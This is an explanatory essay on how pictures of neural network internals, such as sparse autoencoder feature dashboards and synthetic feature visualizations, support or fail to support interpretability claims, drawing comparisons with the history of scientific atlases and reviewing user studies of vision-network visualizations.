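# How pictures of a model's internals shape trust in interpretability claims

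## What are pictures of a model's internals, and what are they used to show?

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training procedure and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers who look inside a trained network find long lists of numbers. They draw pictures to make sense of these numbers, and much of what they report is highlighted text, maps, diagrams and computer-generated images.

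A picture of a model's internals is faithful if it matches what the model computes, regardless of how plausible it looks. Whether people believe the picture is a separate question.

### Activations, units and features

Activations are the numbers that parts of a network produce while processing an input. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of activations for each token. Each position in the list is a unit, often called a neuron.

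Early interpretability researchers examined units one at a time, hoping each would represent one thing. Many units turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they are active for several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has units by spreading each property over many units. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic units can arise in other ways.

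If properties are spread over units, it is natural to look for directions. A list of three activations is a point in three-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed proportion among the three numbers. Real lists run to thousands of numbers, but the geometry is the same. A feature is a direction (or a learned unit) that researchers take to stand for one property of the input. Researchers also use "feature" for the property itself, which causes some confusion. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the philosophers' distinction between a vehicle, which is the thing inside the system that carries information, and its content, which is what the information is about. If a direction carries information about the Golden Gate Bridge, the direction is the vehicle and the bridge is the content. "Feature" here always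 means the vehicle.

The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_Fd_F

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a dictionary vector with as many entries as x, and b is a constant offset. Each f is a strength, zero or positive, that the autoencoder computes from x. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and its reconstruction plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the strengths, with each d kept at length one. The penalty drives most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active on any one token.

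Suppose a layer produces just three numbers, the offset is zero, and the dictionary holds four vectors: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (3.1, 4, 2) then has more than one description. Strengths of 3.1, 4 and 2 on the three simple vectors reproduce it exactly. A strength of 5 on (0.6, 0.8, 0) and 2 on (0, 0, 1) gives (3, 4, 2), which is slightly off but uses only two features. With λ at 0.1, the exact description has a loss of 0.91 and the shorter one 0.71, so training favors the shorter one. With λ at 0.001, the losses are about 0.009 and 0.017, so training favors the exact one. The features a researcher would go on to draw for the same activation therefore depend on the value chosen for λ.

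### Five kinds of picture

Most pictures in the field belong to one of five kinds.

- A feature visualization is a synthetic image. An optimization procedure adjusts the image until it activates a chosen unit of a vision network strongly.
- A feature dashboard is a page about one feature. It shows the top-activating examples, which are the inputs from a dataset on which the feature's activation is highest, along with statistics and a short label.
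- A two-dimensional map shows many features or activations as points on a plane. A dimensionality reduction method, commonly t-SNE or UMAP, computes the positions so that neighbors in the original space tend to remain neighbors on the page.
- An attribution graph is a diagram of the features active while a model produces one output, with arrows for the estimated influence of one feature on another.
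- An illustration is a drawing that explains an idea or decorates an article, such as a sketch of arrows in a plane to convey superposition. Nobody computes it from a model's activations, and it is evidence of nothing about any particular model.

### From activations to the printed page

Researchers make many decisions when they turn raw numbers into any of these pictures. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) published a feature that they labeled "Golden Gate Bridge". Below the label, they show five snippets of text that each mention the bridge, with the relevant words shaded orange.

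The model is Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial product of Anthropic, which ran the study. The researchers took activations from the middle layer, partly because the activations they read there took little compute to work with and partly because they expected to find abstract features there. Their data was only text and included none of the chat-format conversations on which Anthropic had finetuned the model. The bridge feature was still active on photographs of the bridge.

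"Scaling Monosemanticity" uses three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The size of the autoencoder affects which features can be pictured. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the largest. The paper sets the sparsity penalty at 5, which tended to give interpretable features, but admits to "little confidence" that its way of scoring autoencoders was optimal.

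Templeton and colleagues first picked a handful of features with straightforward interpretations from millions, and they warn that these do not represent the rest. For each one, they then printed excerpts from the 20 texts that activated it most, colored on a scale from white for no activation to orange for the strongest. These excerpts leave out weaker activations, which for the Golden Gate Bridge feature occur for other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The label was added last and is an interpretation of what the autoencoder supplies, which is a numbered direction, in this case feature 31,164,353.

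None of these choices is improper, and the researchers disclose all of them, but a different choice at almost any step would have produced a different picture of the same model. A reader who looks only at the five orange snippets sees the results of the selection, coloring and labeling, and has to read the methods section to learn what came before.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

People use pictures like this one to support at least four claims, and evidence for one claim may not support the others.

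The most modest claim about a feature is that it exists. A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary of features whatever activations it is trained on, so appearing in the dictionary is weak evidence that a feature exists. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares what common methods establish with what researchers would like to conclude from them. Training a sparse autoencoder establishes that a set of directions reconstructs the training activations sparsely, but not that the set is unique. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the features stay the same, though frequent and clear ones tend to return. Better evidence would be that the feature recurs across training runs and dictionary sizes, and that nothing like it appears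 in a randomized control, which runs the same analysis on a model or method whose learned parts have been replaced by random values. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct decomposition. On their view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention, so the claim that a feature exists is less absolute than it sounds.

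A label adds a claim about what a feature means. Specificity means that the property is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity means that the feature is active when the property is present. Top-activating examples are evidence only of specificity, and only for strong activations. Templeton and colleagues also had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each featured direction on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the label well, and the match weakened as activations did. Sensitivity was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased supply of text about the property. As a basic check, they gave the model under study the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. This is good evidence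 for the label, but the orange snippets don't show it.

A display of when a feature is active cannot show whether the model uses that feature, because use is a causal claim. Joshi and colleagues explain why with the example of a model that refuses some requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, this shows only that refusal can be decoded there, since an earlier part of the network may be driving both the activations and the refusal. If researchers replace the activations and the refusal rate changes, they have shown an effect under the conditions they tested. A counterfactual claim about what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with needs still stronger evidence.

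Templeton and colleagues intervened on the bridge feature by holding its activation at ten times the highest value in their data, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They consider such results compelling evidence that their labels match how the model uses its features. The experiment shows that the feature's direction can drive the output. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally uses the feature, because the activation was far outside the normal range and the researchers applied it where the feature had been inactive.

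Setting a feature to zero where it is naturally active is a more direct test of whether the model uses it. The same researchers did this with a prompt in which John says "I want to be alone right now" and the model must complete "John feels". The two features with the largest effect on the answer "sad", as opposed to "happy", were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. When the researchers instead ranked features by average activation, excluding those that respond to the start of the text, features for the "be" in "want to be" and for the word "alone" displaced the sadness feature near the top. A picture of the most active features would therefore have been a poor guide to which ones the model used for its answer, even though it showed their activity accurately.

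The last claim is that the picture, or set of pictures, covers most of what matters. Supporting it requires an estimate of how much there is to cover. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest dictionary. Their reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations of a single layer. They think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. Coverage matters a great deal to someone who wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous feature, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to show that a bridge feature exists. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 percent of a model's computation, finds no mechanism for deception and reports that there is none. They recommend that researchers state what fraction they examined and limit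 their conclusions accordingly.

### Trust in what?

Sharkey and colleagues hope that, among other benefits, a better understanding of AI systems would let people trust them enough to rely on them where safety is critical. But "trust" covers several things, and a picture can affect each differently.

Trusting a model means being willing to rely on what it does, while trusting a claim about the model means believing, for example, that a certain feature stands for deception. One kind of trust can rise while the other falls. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and power-seeking, and a reader convinced by the dashboards for those features might well trust the model less. That reader could also be going too far, since the researchers caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying are different things. Barez and colleagues describe the opposite mistake,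 false confidence, in which people believe a model is safe because someone has analyzed parts of it, while the dangerous behavior is in parts that nobody examined.

Trust in a model's output, or in a claim about the model, is calibrated when it is high where the output or claim is right and low where it is wrong. False trust means accepting something wrong. For example, two readers might each judge ten feature labels, seven of which are correct. The first reader accepts exactly the seven correct labels. The second also accepts seven, but includes all three wrong labels and so rejects three correct ones. A survey that counted only how many labels each reader accepted would give both the same score.

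## How did makers of scientific atlases decide which pictures to trust?

Researchers who draw a model's internals have to choose which examples to show, how much to clean them up and what to write beside them. Anatomists, botanists and astronomers faced the same choices for centuries when making scientific atlases, and many explained their decisions in print. In *The Image of Objectivity* (1992), the historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison used these explanations to argue that scientists' reasons for trusting a picture have changed over time. They described objectivity as only one of those reasons, and a fairly recent one. They later expanded the article into a book, *Objectivity* (2007).

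### What an atlas is for

A scientific atlas is a heavily illustrated volume of the things a science studies, such as organs, constellations, plants, X-rays or the tracks of particles. There are too many individual cases, and they all differ. A doctor who had seen only one liver could not tell which of its peculiarities mattered. The atlas maker therefore picks or constructs a few examples for everyone in the field to use. Daston and Galison call such shared, manageable representatives of the part of nature under study "working objects". A type specimen, the individual plant or animal that stands for its species, can also be one. Working objects are neither raw nature nor theories. Scientists form concepts from them and apply concepts to them.

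Readers also learn from an atlas how to look at specimens. Students learn what a typical liver looks like, and when X-rays were new, even experienced doctors had to learn how to read them. A mistake in an atlas can therefore do more harm than one in an ordinary illustration, because readers use the atlas to judge other specimens.

Every atlas maker claims to be accurate, but an accurate picture could show either one particular liver or the liver in general. Daston and Galison call the norms that settle this choice epistemic virtues, and they describe three: truth-to-nature, mechanical objectivity and trained judgment. Galison (2019), in *Epistemic Virtues*, presents each as the answer to a fear about how knowledge can go wrong.

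### Truth-to-nature: drawing the ideal

Bernhard Albinus, professor of anatomy at Leiden, published an influential atlas of the human skeleton and muscles in 1747. He cleaned and reassembled a skeleton, propped it up, and checked the position of its bones against a very thin man who stood naked beside it. Albinus then put up two grids, one about four feet from the skeleton and the other about forty. His artist, Jan Wandelaar, stood where the two grids lined up and copied the skeleton square by square onto a plate ruled with the same pattern.

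Albinus chose a male skeleton of middle height without blemish. Where it still fell short of the ideal, he corrected the drawing, as a painter might improve a handsome face, so the picture is not a portrait of that skeleton. He saw no conflict between exactness and correction. He considered the ideal skeleton as real as any individual one, though only someone with long experience of individual skeletons could know it.

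Truth-to-nature protects readers from mistaking a cracked rib or a caterpillar-eaten leaf for a feature of the whole species. Its weakness is that the ideal reflects its maker's tastes and assumptions. Albinus, for example, assumed that a perfect skeleton was male. Galison adds that idealizing caused little trouble while only a few celebrated figures did it. In the nineteenth century, many more scientists began idealizing the same objects, and their ideals contradicted one another.

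Some atlas makers who sought truth-to-nature drew individual specimens rather than ideals. The British anatomist William Hunter, in his 1774 atlas of the pregnant womb, claimed to show each object exactly as he saw it. He admitted that a figure combining several specimens could be clearer. He also injected a womb with spirits to restore the shape it had when he first opened the abdomen, so his "simple portrait" showed a specimen he had altered.

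### Mechanical objectivity: keeping the maker out

By the middle of the nineteenth century, scientists had begun to distrust their own judgment. They turned to tracing, photography and self-recording instruments to reproduce objects with as little interference as possible. The word "mechanical" covered any fixed procedure that did this, whether or not it used a machine.

Erwin Christeller, who published an atlas of healthy and diseased organs in 1927, was extreme in his reliance on mechanical reproduction. He advised fellow anatomists to have technicians reproduce their specimens by purely mechanical means. He removed dust and crack lines from his own pictures but left in the torn edges of the tissue, because he felt obliged to show the limits of the technique. He granted that drawings had many advantages, including better color, but thought photographs far superior as proof. Others had already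 kept such flaws in their drawings. In *The Journalist, the Scientist, and Objectivity* (2015), Galison describes the Leipzig physiologist Otto Funke, who in the 1850s drew the yellow fringe at the edge of his microscope's field of view, although he knew the optics caused it.

This virtue keeps atlas makers from altering a picture to show what they hope to see. But it also leaves the instrument's defects in the picture, which is often blurred, gray and harder to learn from than a good drawing. A faithful picture of one individual also cannot show what is normal. Rudolf Grashey, who published a standard atlas of X-rays in the early twentieth century, dealt with this by printing X-rays of many individuals and leaving readers to work out the general pattern. He gave prominence to rare but healthy shapes so that doctors would not mistake them for disease, and he called these pictures "wanted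 posters."

An automatic procedure can also produce a picture of something that doesn't exist. In 1878 Francis Galton described a way to find the typical face of a group, such as violent criminals, by exposing one photographic plate to many portraits in turn. The method kept out the artist's imagination, but the resulting face belonged to no real person, and someone still had to choose which portraits to include.

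Mechanical pictures soon acquired more authority than their users thought they deserved. Around 1900, American surgeons worried about X-rays as evidence in malpractice suits. They knew that moving the tube, the plate or the patient could exaggerate a deformity or hide it. One doctor predicted that lawyers would call the pictures infallible and that some judges and juries would agree. Daston and Galison think he was right. This is weak evidence about juries, because the surgeons had money and reputations at stake and nobody measured what jurors believed. It is better evidence that specialists already saw that a picture could convince people more than its reliability justified.

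### Trained judgment: letting experts interpret

In the twentieth century, some atlas makers began to defend interpretation again. The preface to a 1941 atlas of electroencephalography, the recording of the brain's electrical activity, promised to train readers to make diagnoses at a glance. It recommended measurements wherever possible but called a "seeing eye" the most valuable instrument. Galison describes a different difficulty for the makers of magnetograms, which map the sun's magnetic field. They could have printed exactly what their machines produced, but readers, unlike the makers, would not have known which marks came from the sun and which from the machine.

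Ordinary people could learn this skill, unlike the insight of an Albinus. The electroencephalographers offered to teach it in a course of several weeks. Physicists similarly trained people to scan photographs of particle tracks. A scanner who knew all the familiar kinds of track could alert a senior physicist to an unfamiliar one, which might be a discovery.

Trained judgment helps when artifacts are common and nobody can write down a rule for recognizing a pattern, but readers then have to rely on the expert. Experts who learned from the same atlas may also share its mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

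### Worthington's splashes

Arthur Worthington, a British physicist, spent many years studying what happens when a drop hits a surface. A splash lasts a fraction of a second, and in steady light its stages blur together. *The Splash of a Drop* (1895), the text of an 1894 London lecture, describes how he observed them one at a time. An electromagnet released a drop and an ivory ball at the same moment. The ball struck a plate and broke a circuit, which set off a spark that lit the splash, and Worthington drew the image that lingered in his eye. To see a later stage, he lowered the plate and let another drop fall. When the ball fell one foot, lowering the plate by a quarter of an inch delayed the spark by about 0.0026 seconds.

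Worthington's series of drawings for a drop of mercury falling three inches onto glass has thirty stages, covering about a twentieth of a second. About 24 rays shoot out and join in pairs to make 12 lobes, which then draw back toward the center. The drawings are strikingly symmetrical, which suited his explanation. He argued that the rim of a splash divides in the same way that surface tension breaks a thin cylinder of liquid into evenly spaced drops.

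Drops stuck slightly to the glass that held them and wobbled as they fell, so two drops at the same setting gave somewhat different splashes. Worthington made many drawings of each stage and picked a consecutive series, guided by his theory. He warned the audience that they were therefore getting an account by a "fallible human historian" and that it would benefit from independent confirmation.

That confirmation had just become possible because photographic plates were now sensitive enough to record a splash by the light of a spark lasting less than ten millionths of a second. Worthington and his colleague R. S. Cole had taken their first successful photographs a few weeks earlier. The photographs agreed with the drawings in many details, but the photographed splashes were noticeably less regular.

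Worthington offered two explanations for the regularity of the splashes he had drawn. His original drawings included many irregular figures, but he had left them out because the same irregularity never came twice. An observer who works like this ends up with an ideal in mind, an "Auto-Splash" that may never occur. He also suspected his eyesight. Nobody can attend to every ray in a brief flash, and he thought that observers fix on a part where the rays are evenly spaced and imagine the rest. When he projected an irregular photograph for an instant, most people reported a regular star. On several occasions he watched a splash while the camera recorded it and noted "quite regular", but the photograph showed otherwise. He added that the darkness needed for photography made it harder to see.

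The trouble with his eyesight is the more worrying of the two, because Worthington could have published every drawing he ever made and still have overstated the symmetry. The drawings were still a good guide to the mechanism, even though they made splashes look more regular than they are. He also learned from the photographs that a sinking drop throws up several sets of arms in succession, which largely explained why the number of arms had seemed to vary so much.

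Worthington later let readers check his method. *A Study of Splashes* (1908) includes four photographs of a falling drop that he took in succession at the same setting of the apparatus. The drop's position differs by up to 4.8 millimeters between them, which corresponds to a timing error of about 1/560 of a second. A single well-timed photograph would have looked better, but readers could not have estimated the error from it.

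### Does the history fit the scheme?

*Objektivität* (2007), the German edition of Daston and Galison's book, opens with Worthington, whose case represents a change throughout the observational sciences. By their account, the photographs came as a shock, and Worthington, plagued by doubt, told his audience that the earlier pictures of perfect drops had to be discarded.

Worthington's tone is calmer in the printed lecture, where he spends most of his time on the drawings, introduces the photographs as welcome confirmation, and never tells anyone to discard the earlier work. Daston and Galison treat his phrase "objective view" as the name of a new ideal, but in the lecture he uses it more narrowly, to distinguish a photograph of the lit drop from a shadow photograph, which records only an outline. He had plainly learned to distrust his eye, but in the lecture he seems more to be correcting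 his earlier work than adopting a new ideal.

The photographs also needed human judgment. Each one shows a different drop, so Worthington still had to build the sequence. Most of the photographs in the printed lecture are reproduced as engravings, and he left some out because he could not reproduce them satisfactorily.

*Made real*, an essay on nineteenth-century scientific illustration, extends this kind of observation into a general criticism that Daston and Galison's emphasis on self-recording devices draws attention away from the messy work of reproducing images by lithography, hand-colored engraving and photomechanical printing. It examines Luke Howard's drawings of clouds and James Nasmyth's photographs of the moon, and concludes that scientists were more flexible about truthful depiction than historians had supposed. It suggests that "manufactured" may describe their pictures better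 than "mechanical".

Daston and Galison had already conceded part of this in 1992, when they wrote that no device ever rid the atlases of judgment entirely. Their subject was what scientists were striving for. Galison makes a related point in his essay *Scientific Forms of Sight*, where he treats mechanical objectivity as a way of coordinating the observer with the thing observed. It doesn't require a camera, which is why Funke could practice it in drawings. This is a fair answer to the charge that printing was messy, but it makes the scheme harder to test, because if professing restraint is enough, even a heavily worked picture is no evidence against the scheme.

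Galison calls the sequence of three periods an oversimplification and says that mechanical objectivity supplemented truth-to-nature without eliminating it. For someone choosing a figure today, the trade-offs matter more than the dates, and the critics' evidence doesn't undermine those trade-offs.

### Conventions, copies and diagrams

The three virtues concern how pictures are made, but readers can still misunderstand a well-made picture if they do not know its conventions. The historian Martin Rudwick showed this for geology in a 1976 article, *The Emergence of a Visual Language for Geological Science*, which covers the years from 1760 to 1840. In that period, maps, sections and landscape views went from being rare in geological books to presenting much of the argument. A geological section shows a vertical slice through the ground, but the geologist has usually seen only the surface and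 perhaps a cliff or a mine, and has inferred the rest. Sections also often exaggerate heights. Geologists learn through practice to allow for the inference and the exaggeration, while an outsider may mistake the section for a direct view of the rock.

In the 1986 essay *Visualization and Cognition*, the French sociologist of science Bruno Latour argued that scientists depend heavily on flat images, such as maps and graphs, because people can carry them across the world unchanged, copy them easily, lay them beside others and put them in a text. He called such things immutable mobiles. One of his examples is the explorer La Pérouse, who met Pacific islanders who could draw their coast in the sand. They had little use for a permanent copy, but La Pérouse needed one on paper to take back to France. This mobility helps distant readers examine the same evidence, but it also allows a picture to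 circulate without its methods section or the cases its maker rejected.

In *The Externalized Retina* (1988), the sociologist Michael Lynch studied biological publications that print a photograph beside a diagram of the same thing. The diagram leaves out clutter, makes similar parts uniform, sharpens boundaries and adds names. A reader who has seen the diagram then finds the same parts in the photograph. Much of the shaping happens before anyone takes a picture, when researchers stain, mark and slice specimens to make them measurable. The photograph is therefore a less independent check on the diagram than it seems.

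Image-editing software later made it easy to tidy the photograph itself. In *What's in a Picture?* (2004), Mike Rossner, then managing editor of the *Journal of Cell Biology*, and the cell biologist Kenneth Yamada explained the journal's rules. Authors may not enhance, obscure, move, remove or introduce any specific feature within an image. They may adjust brightness or contrast only across the whole image, and only if this hides nothing in the original. They must disclose nonlinear adjustments in the legend and show clearly where they joined images from different sources.

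Those rules turn much of mechanical objectivity into editorial policy. They cover what authors do to an image after taking it but not how they choose which cells to photograph, so Worthington could have followed every rule and still published only his most symmetrical splash.

### Three rules for choosing a figure

Interpretability researchers have far more features than they can print, so they need a rule for choosing which to show, and each of the three virtues suggests one.

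**Showing the clearest example** is the counterpart of truth-to-nature. Templeton and colleagues did this when they picked a few easily interpreted features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Curated images of single neurons in vision networks are chosen the same way. A clear example best explains what a feature is supposed to be, and it can support a claim that something exists if the researcher has checked it by other means. It cannot show how common such cases are, and readers see only the features that fit the researcher's idea of a good one.

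**A researcher can show an unselected sample** by fixing a procedure in advance and printing whatever it yields, as mechanical objectivity would require. If 70 of 100 features drawn at random from a large dictionary fit their labels, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the share in the whole dictionary probably lies between 61 and 79 percent. A handful of chosen examples doesn't allow such an estimate. But random samples usually miss rare things. In a dictionary of 34 million features, a sample of 100 has about one chance in 340,000 of including any particular feature.

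An automatic procedure can also produce an unrepresentative sample. Nobody picks a dashboard's top-activating examples by hand, but they show each feature at its strongest, so even a random set of features may look tidier than it is. Researchers have to choose both the features and the inputs shown for each one, and sampling one at random does not correct a bias in the other.

One option, based on trained judgment, is to show an expert's annotated reading, in which a researcher groups features, names them, sets aside apparent artifacts and explains what remains. Raw output from a network is often unreadable without such annotation. But Lynch's work suggests that readers who have seen a label will find it in the examples. A sensible precaution is to have several people annotate the same material separately and to publish the examples without labels as well.

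In the discussion after Galison's talk, the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis raised another option, pointing out that some of the better sorting algorithms represent a category by its borderline members. He was not sure whether any atlas had done this, but Grashey's wanted posters come close. A figure for a feature could show weakly activating examples that the label barely fits, next to near misses that it doesn't fit. This would be less impressive than a row of perfect matches, but it would show readers much more about where the label stops applying.

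### Where the comparison fails

Interpretability researchers have borrowed the word "atlas" for the Activation Atlas, a two-dimensional map of a vision network's activations. Albinus could compare his engraving with the bones, but nobody can compare a picture of a feature with the feature itself by eye, because a feature is a direction and has no visible form. The picture's shapes, colors and positions all come from a method that someone chose.

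Atlases of X-rays are a closer parallel, since their makers could not directly see what the rays recorded. Grashey knew that some structures did not show up on the plate and that some marks matched nothing an anatomist could find. Flattening a body into two dimensions also distorted it. The remedy was to attach metal tags to the parts of a skeleton, X-ray it, and see where the tags appeared. Interpretability researchers can do something similar by testing a method on a network whose mechanism they already know, though the method may still fail on a large model whose mechanism nobody knows.

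Galison was involved with the Event Horizon Telescope, which makes images of black holes. Its data were so sparse and noisy that researchers could not produce an image without assuming something about it beforehand. If they assumed too much, they might see only what they expected. The collaboration split its imaging teams into groups that worked in secret from one another and then compared results. It also varied the starting assumptions. Retraining a sparse autoencoder with different penalties and starting points is a similar test, although agreement among the results cannot show that their shared assumption of sparsity is correct.

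Interpretability researchers can repeat an observation more easily than atlas makers could. Worthington left out irregular splashes partly because he could never get the same one again. A researcher who saves a model, its input and its settings can usually reproduce an odd activation as often as necessary, changing one thing at a time to look for the cause. Researchers therefore usually can't give Worthington's reason for leaving out awkward cases.

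## Do synthetic images show what a unit in a vision network responds to?

Researchers build steps into the procedure for making feature visualizations so that these synthetic images look natural. The images often contain something recognizable, such as fur, feathers or a dog's face, but because of those steps, this is weaker evidence that the chosen unit detects it than viewers tend to assume.

Most of the research is on convolutional networks, in which a layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Researchers usually treat one filter's outputs, called a channel, as a single unit and average them over the positions.

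### From noise to image

The procedure searches for the image x* with the highest score:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation on image x, R(x) is a penalty for properties that the researchers want to avoid, such as sharp differences between neighboring pixels, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The network itself stays fixed, and only the image changes:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
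2. Run it through the network and compute the score.
3. Compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each pixel.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the score: x ← x + η × gradient, where η is the step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and stop after a set number of rounds.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that activation maximization finds a local maximum, meaning an image where no small change would increase the unit's activation. A very different image may activate the unit more strongly, and a different starting point may lead to a different result.

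Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) made it popular with vivid images from GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The same procedure, applied to a whole layer, produces the DeepDream images that became known as art.

Without any penalty, the method doesn't really work. Olah and colleagues got images full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that the network responded to strongly. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes the same artifacts when the target is a direction in activation space. Researchers have tried many remedies, which Olah and colleagues arrange by how strongly each constrains the image. Mild ones penalize fine detail or blur the image at each step. Others slightly shift, rotate and rescale the image at each step, so that only patterns that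 survive these changes can build up. The strongest search only among realistic images, using a second network that has learned what real photographs look like. These give the most lifelike results, but Olah and colleagues concede that it may then be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the second one.

A two-pixel example shows how a penalty can change a synthetic image. Suppose the pixels have brightness p and q, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the unit's activation is p − 0.5q. The unit then responds most strongly to a white pixel beside a black one. If we subtract a contrast penalty of λ(p − q)² from the activation and maximize the result, the best image is still white beside black when λ is 0.1, but when λ is 1 it has p = 1 and q = 0.75, which is white beside light gray. The unit hasn't changed, but a viewer of the second image would be unlikely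 to guess that it responds to contrast. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that penalties on fine detail also discourage genuine edges.

Their own images took 2,560 steps each. At every step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. They also changed the coordinates in which the search moves, which made fine detail build up more slowly. They were not sure whether this only sped up the search or also changed its result.

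Newer work uses the same formula with different constraints. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to sparse autoencoder features, penalizing large pixel values and differences between neighboring pixels. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO, which fixes how much coarse and fine detail the image contains and adjusts only how that detail is arranged. In every case, part of what the viewer recognizes comes from the researcher's idea of what a natural image looks like.

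### Why not use photographs?

Olah and colleagues argue that optimizing an image to activate a unit separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it, unlike searching a dataset for the photographs that activate the unit most. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear on dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to.

A single synthetic image can mislead too. For one GoogLeNet unit, the procedure produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. The researchers then generated several images at once and rewarded them for differing from one another. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur texture. Photographs that the unit responded to broadly supported this, and one showed a spoon with a similar texture and color. Rewarding difference can also introduce unrelated details, including eyes. Another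 unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

One critic in AI safety research objected that the article featured images chosen for their clarity, while images of typical units deep in a network are much harder to describe. The article's appendix shows every channel in GoogLeNet, so readers can check how typical the featured images are. The critic also noted that the article uses photographs to confirm its interpretations of synthetic images, which raises the question of what the synthetic images add.

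### Can people predict a unit's activation from the images?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested this question experimentally. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a GoogLeNet unit strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

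The ten people in the main experiment were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images, 92 percent with photographs, and close to half the time with no reference images. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Synthetic images therefore do give information about a unit, but less than photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. In a second experiment with 23 people, photographs again helped more than synthetic images, and experts did no better than laypeople.

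Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is fair, but it doesn't settle whether synthetic images are better for other purposes.

The experiment is also relevant to the complaint about selection. Participants did slightly better on units picked as easy to interpret, either by Olah and colleagues or by the experimenters, than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. It also measured how well people could use the images, so it doesn't settle whether the showcased ones look unusually clear.

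If synthetic images are especially good at isolating causes, they should help most when people predict the effect of a change. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each partly covered by a square in a different place. Participants chose the copy that still activated the unit more. Of 323 crowdworkers, 250 passed the attention checks, 50 in each of five groups. Accuracy was 67 percent with synthetic reference images and 60 percent with no reference images. It was 66 to 67 percent with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the key patch. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have given 63 percent without reference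 images.

This is fairly strong evidence against the claimed advantage, at least for GoogLeNet. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because the two lead authors took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better. However, a square of fixed size is crude and may cover both the feature that matters and its surroundings. Synthetic images might still show an advantage with a finer intervention.

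### Are newer networks easier to interpret?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, by then almost a decade old, although larger and more accurate networks might be expected to have clearer units because they have more to spare for separate properties. Photographs again helped participants more than synthetic images did, for every network on which the researchers compared the two.

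Accuracy with photographs was about 80 percent, but the test pairs came from the extremes of each unit's activation range. For two of the networks, the researchers made the task slightly harder by using photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy with synthetic images then fell close to chance. People had learned to recognize the images that activate a unit most strongly without learning much about how it responds to others.

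The comparison between networks is less certain for synthetic images than for photographs, because earlier researchers developed the procedure for generating the images mainly on GoogLeNet. The 2023 team adjusted the number of steps and how strongly the procedure favored varied images for each network, but other settings may still have suited GoogLeNet best.

The two-photograph task has a flaw. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which carry little information about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50 percent, but it was 60.0 percent for one network and 53.6 percent for another. Participants could apparently work out what the unit did not respond to and choose the other photograph. This shortcut helps more with some networks than with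 others, so raw scores are a poor basis for ranking networks. It doesn't explain the advantage of photographs over synthetic images, though. In one condition of the 2020 study, participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weak ones, and they still scored 73 percent with photographs and about 65 percent with synthetic images.

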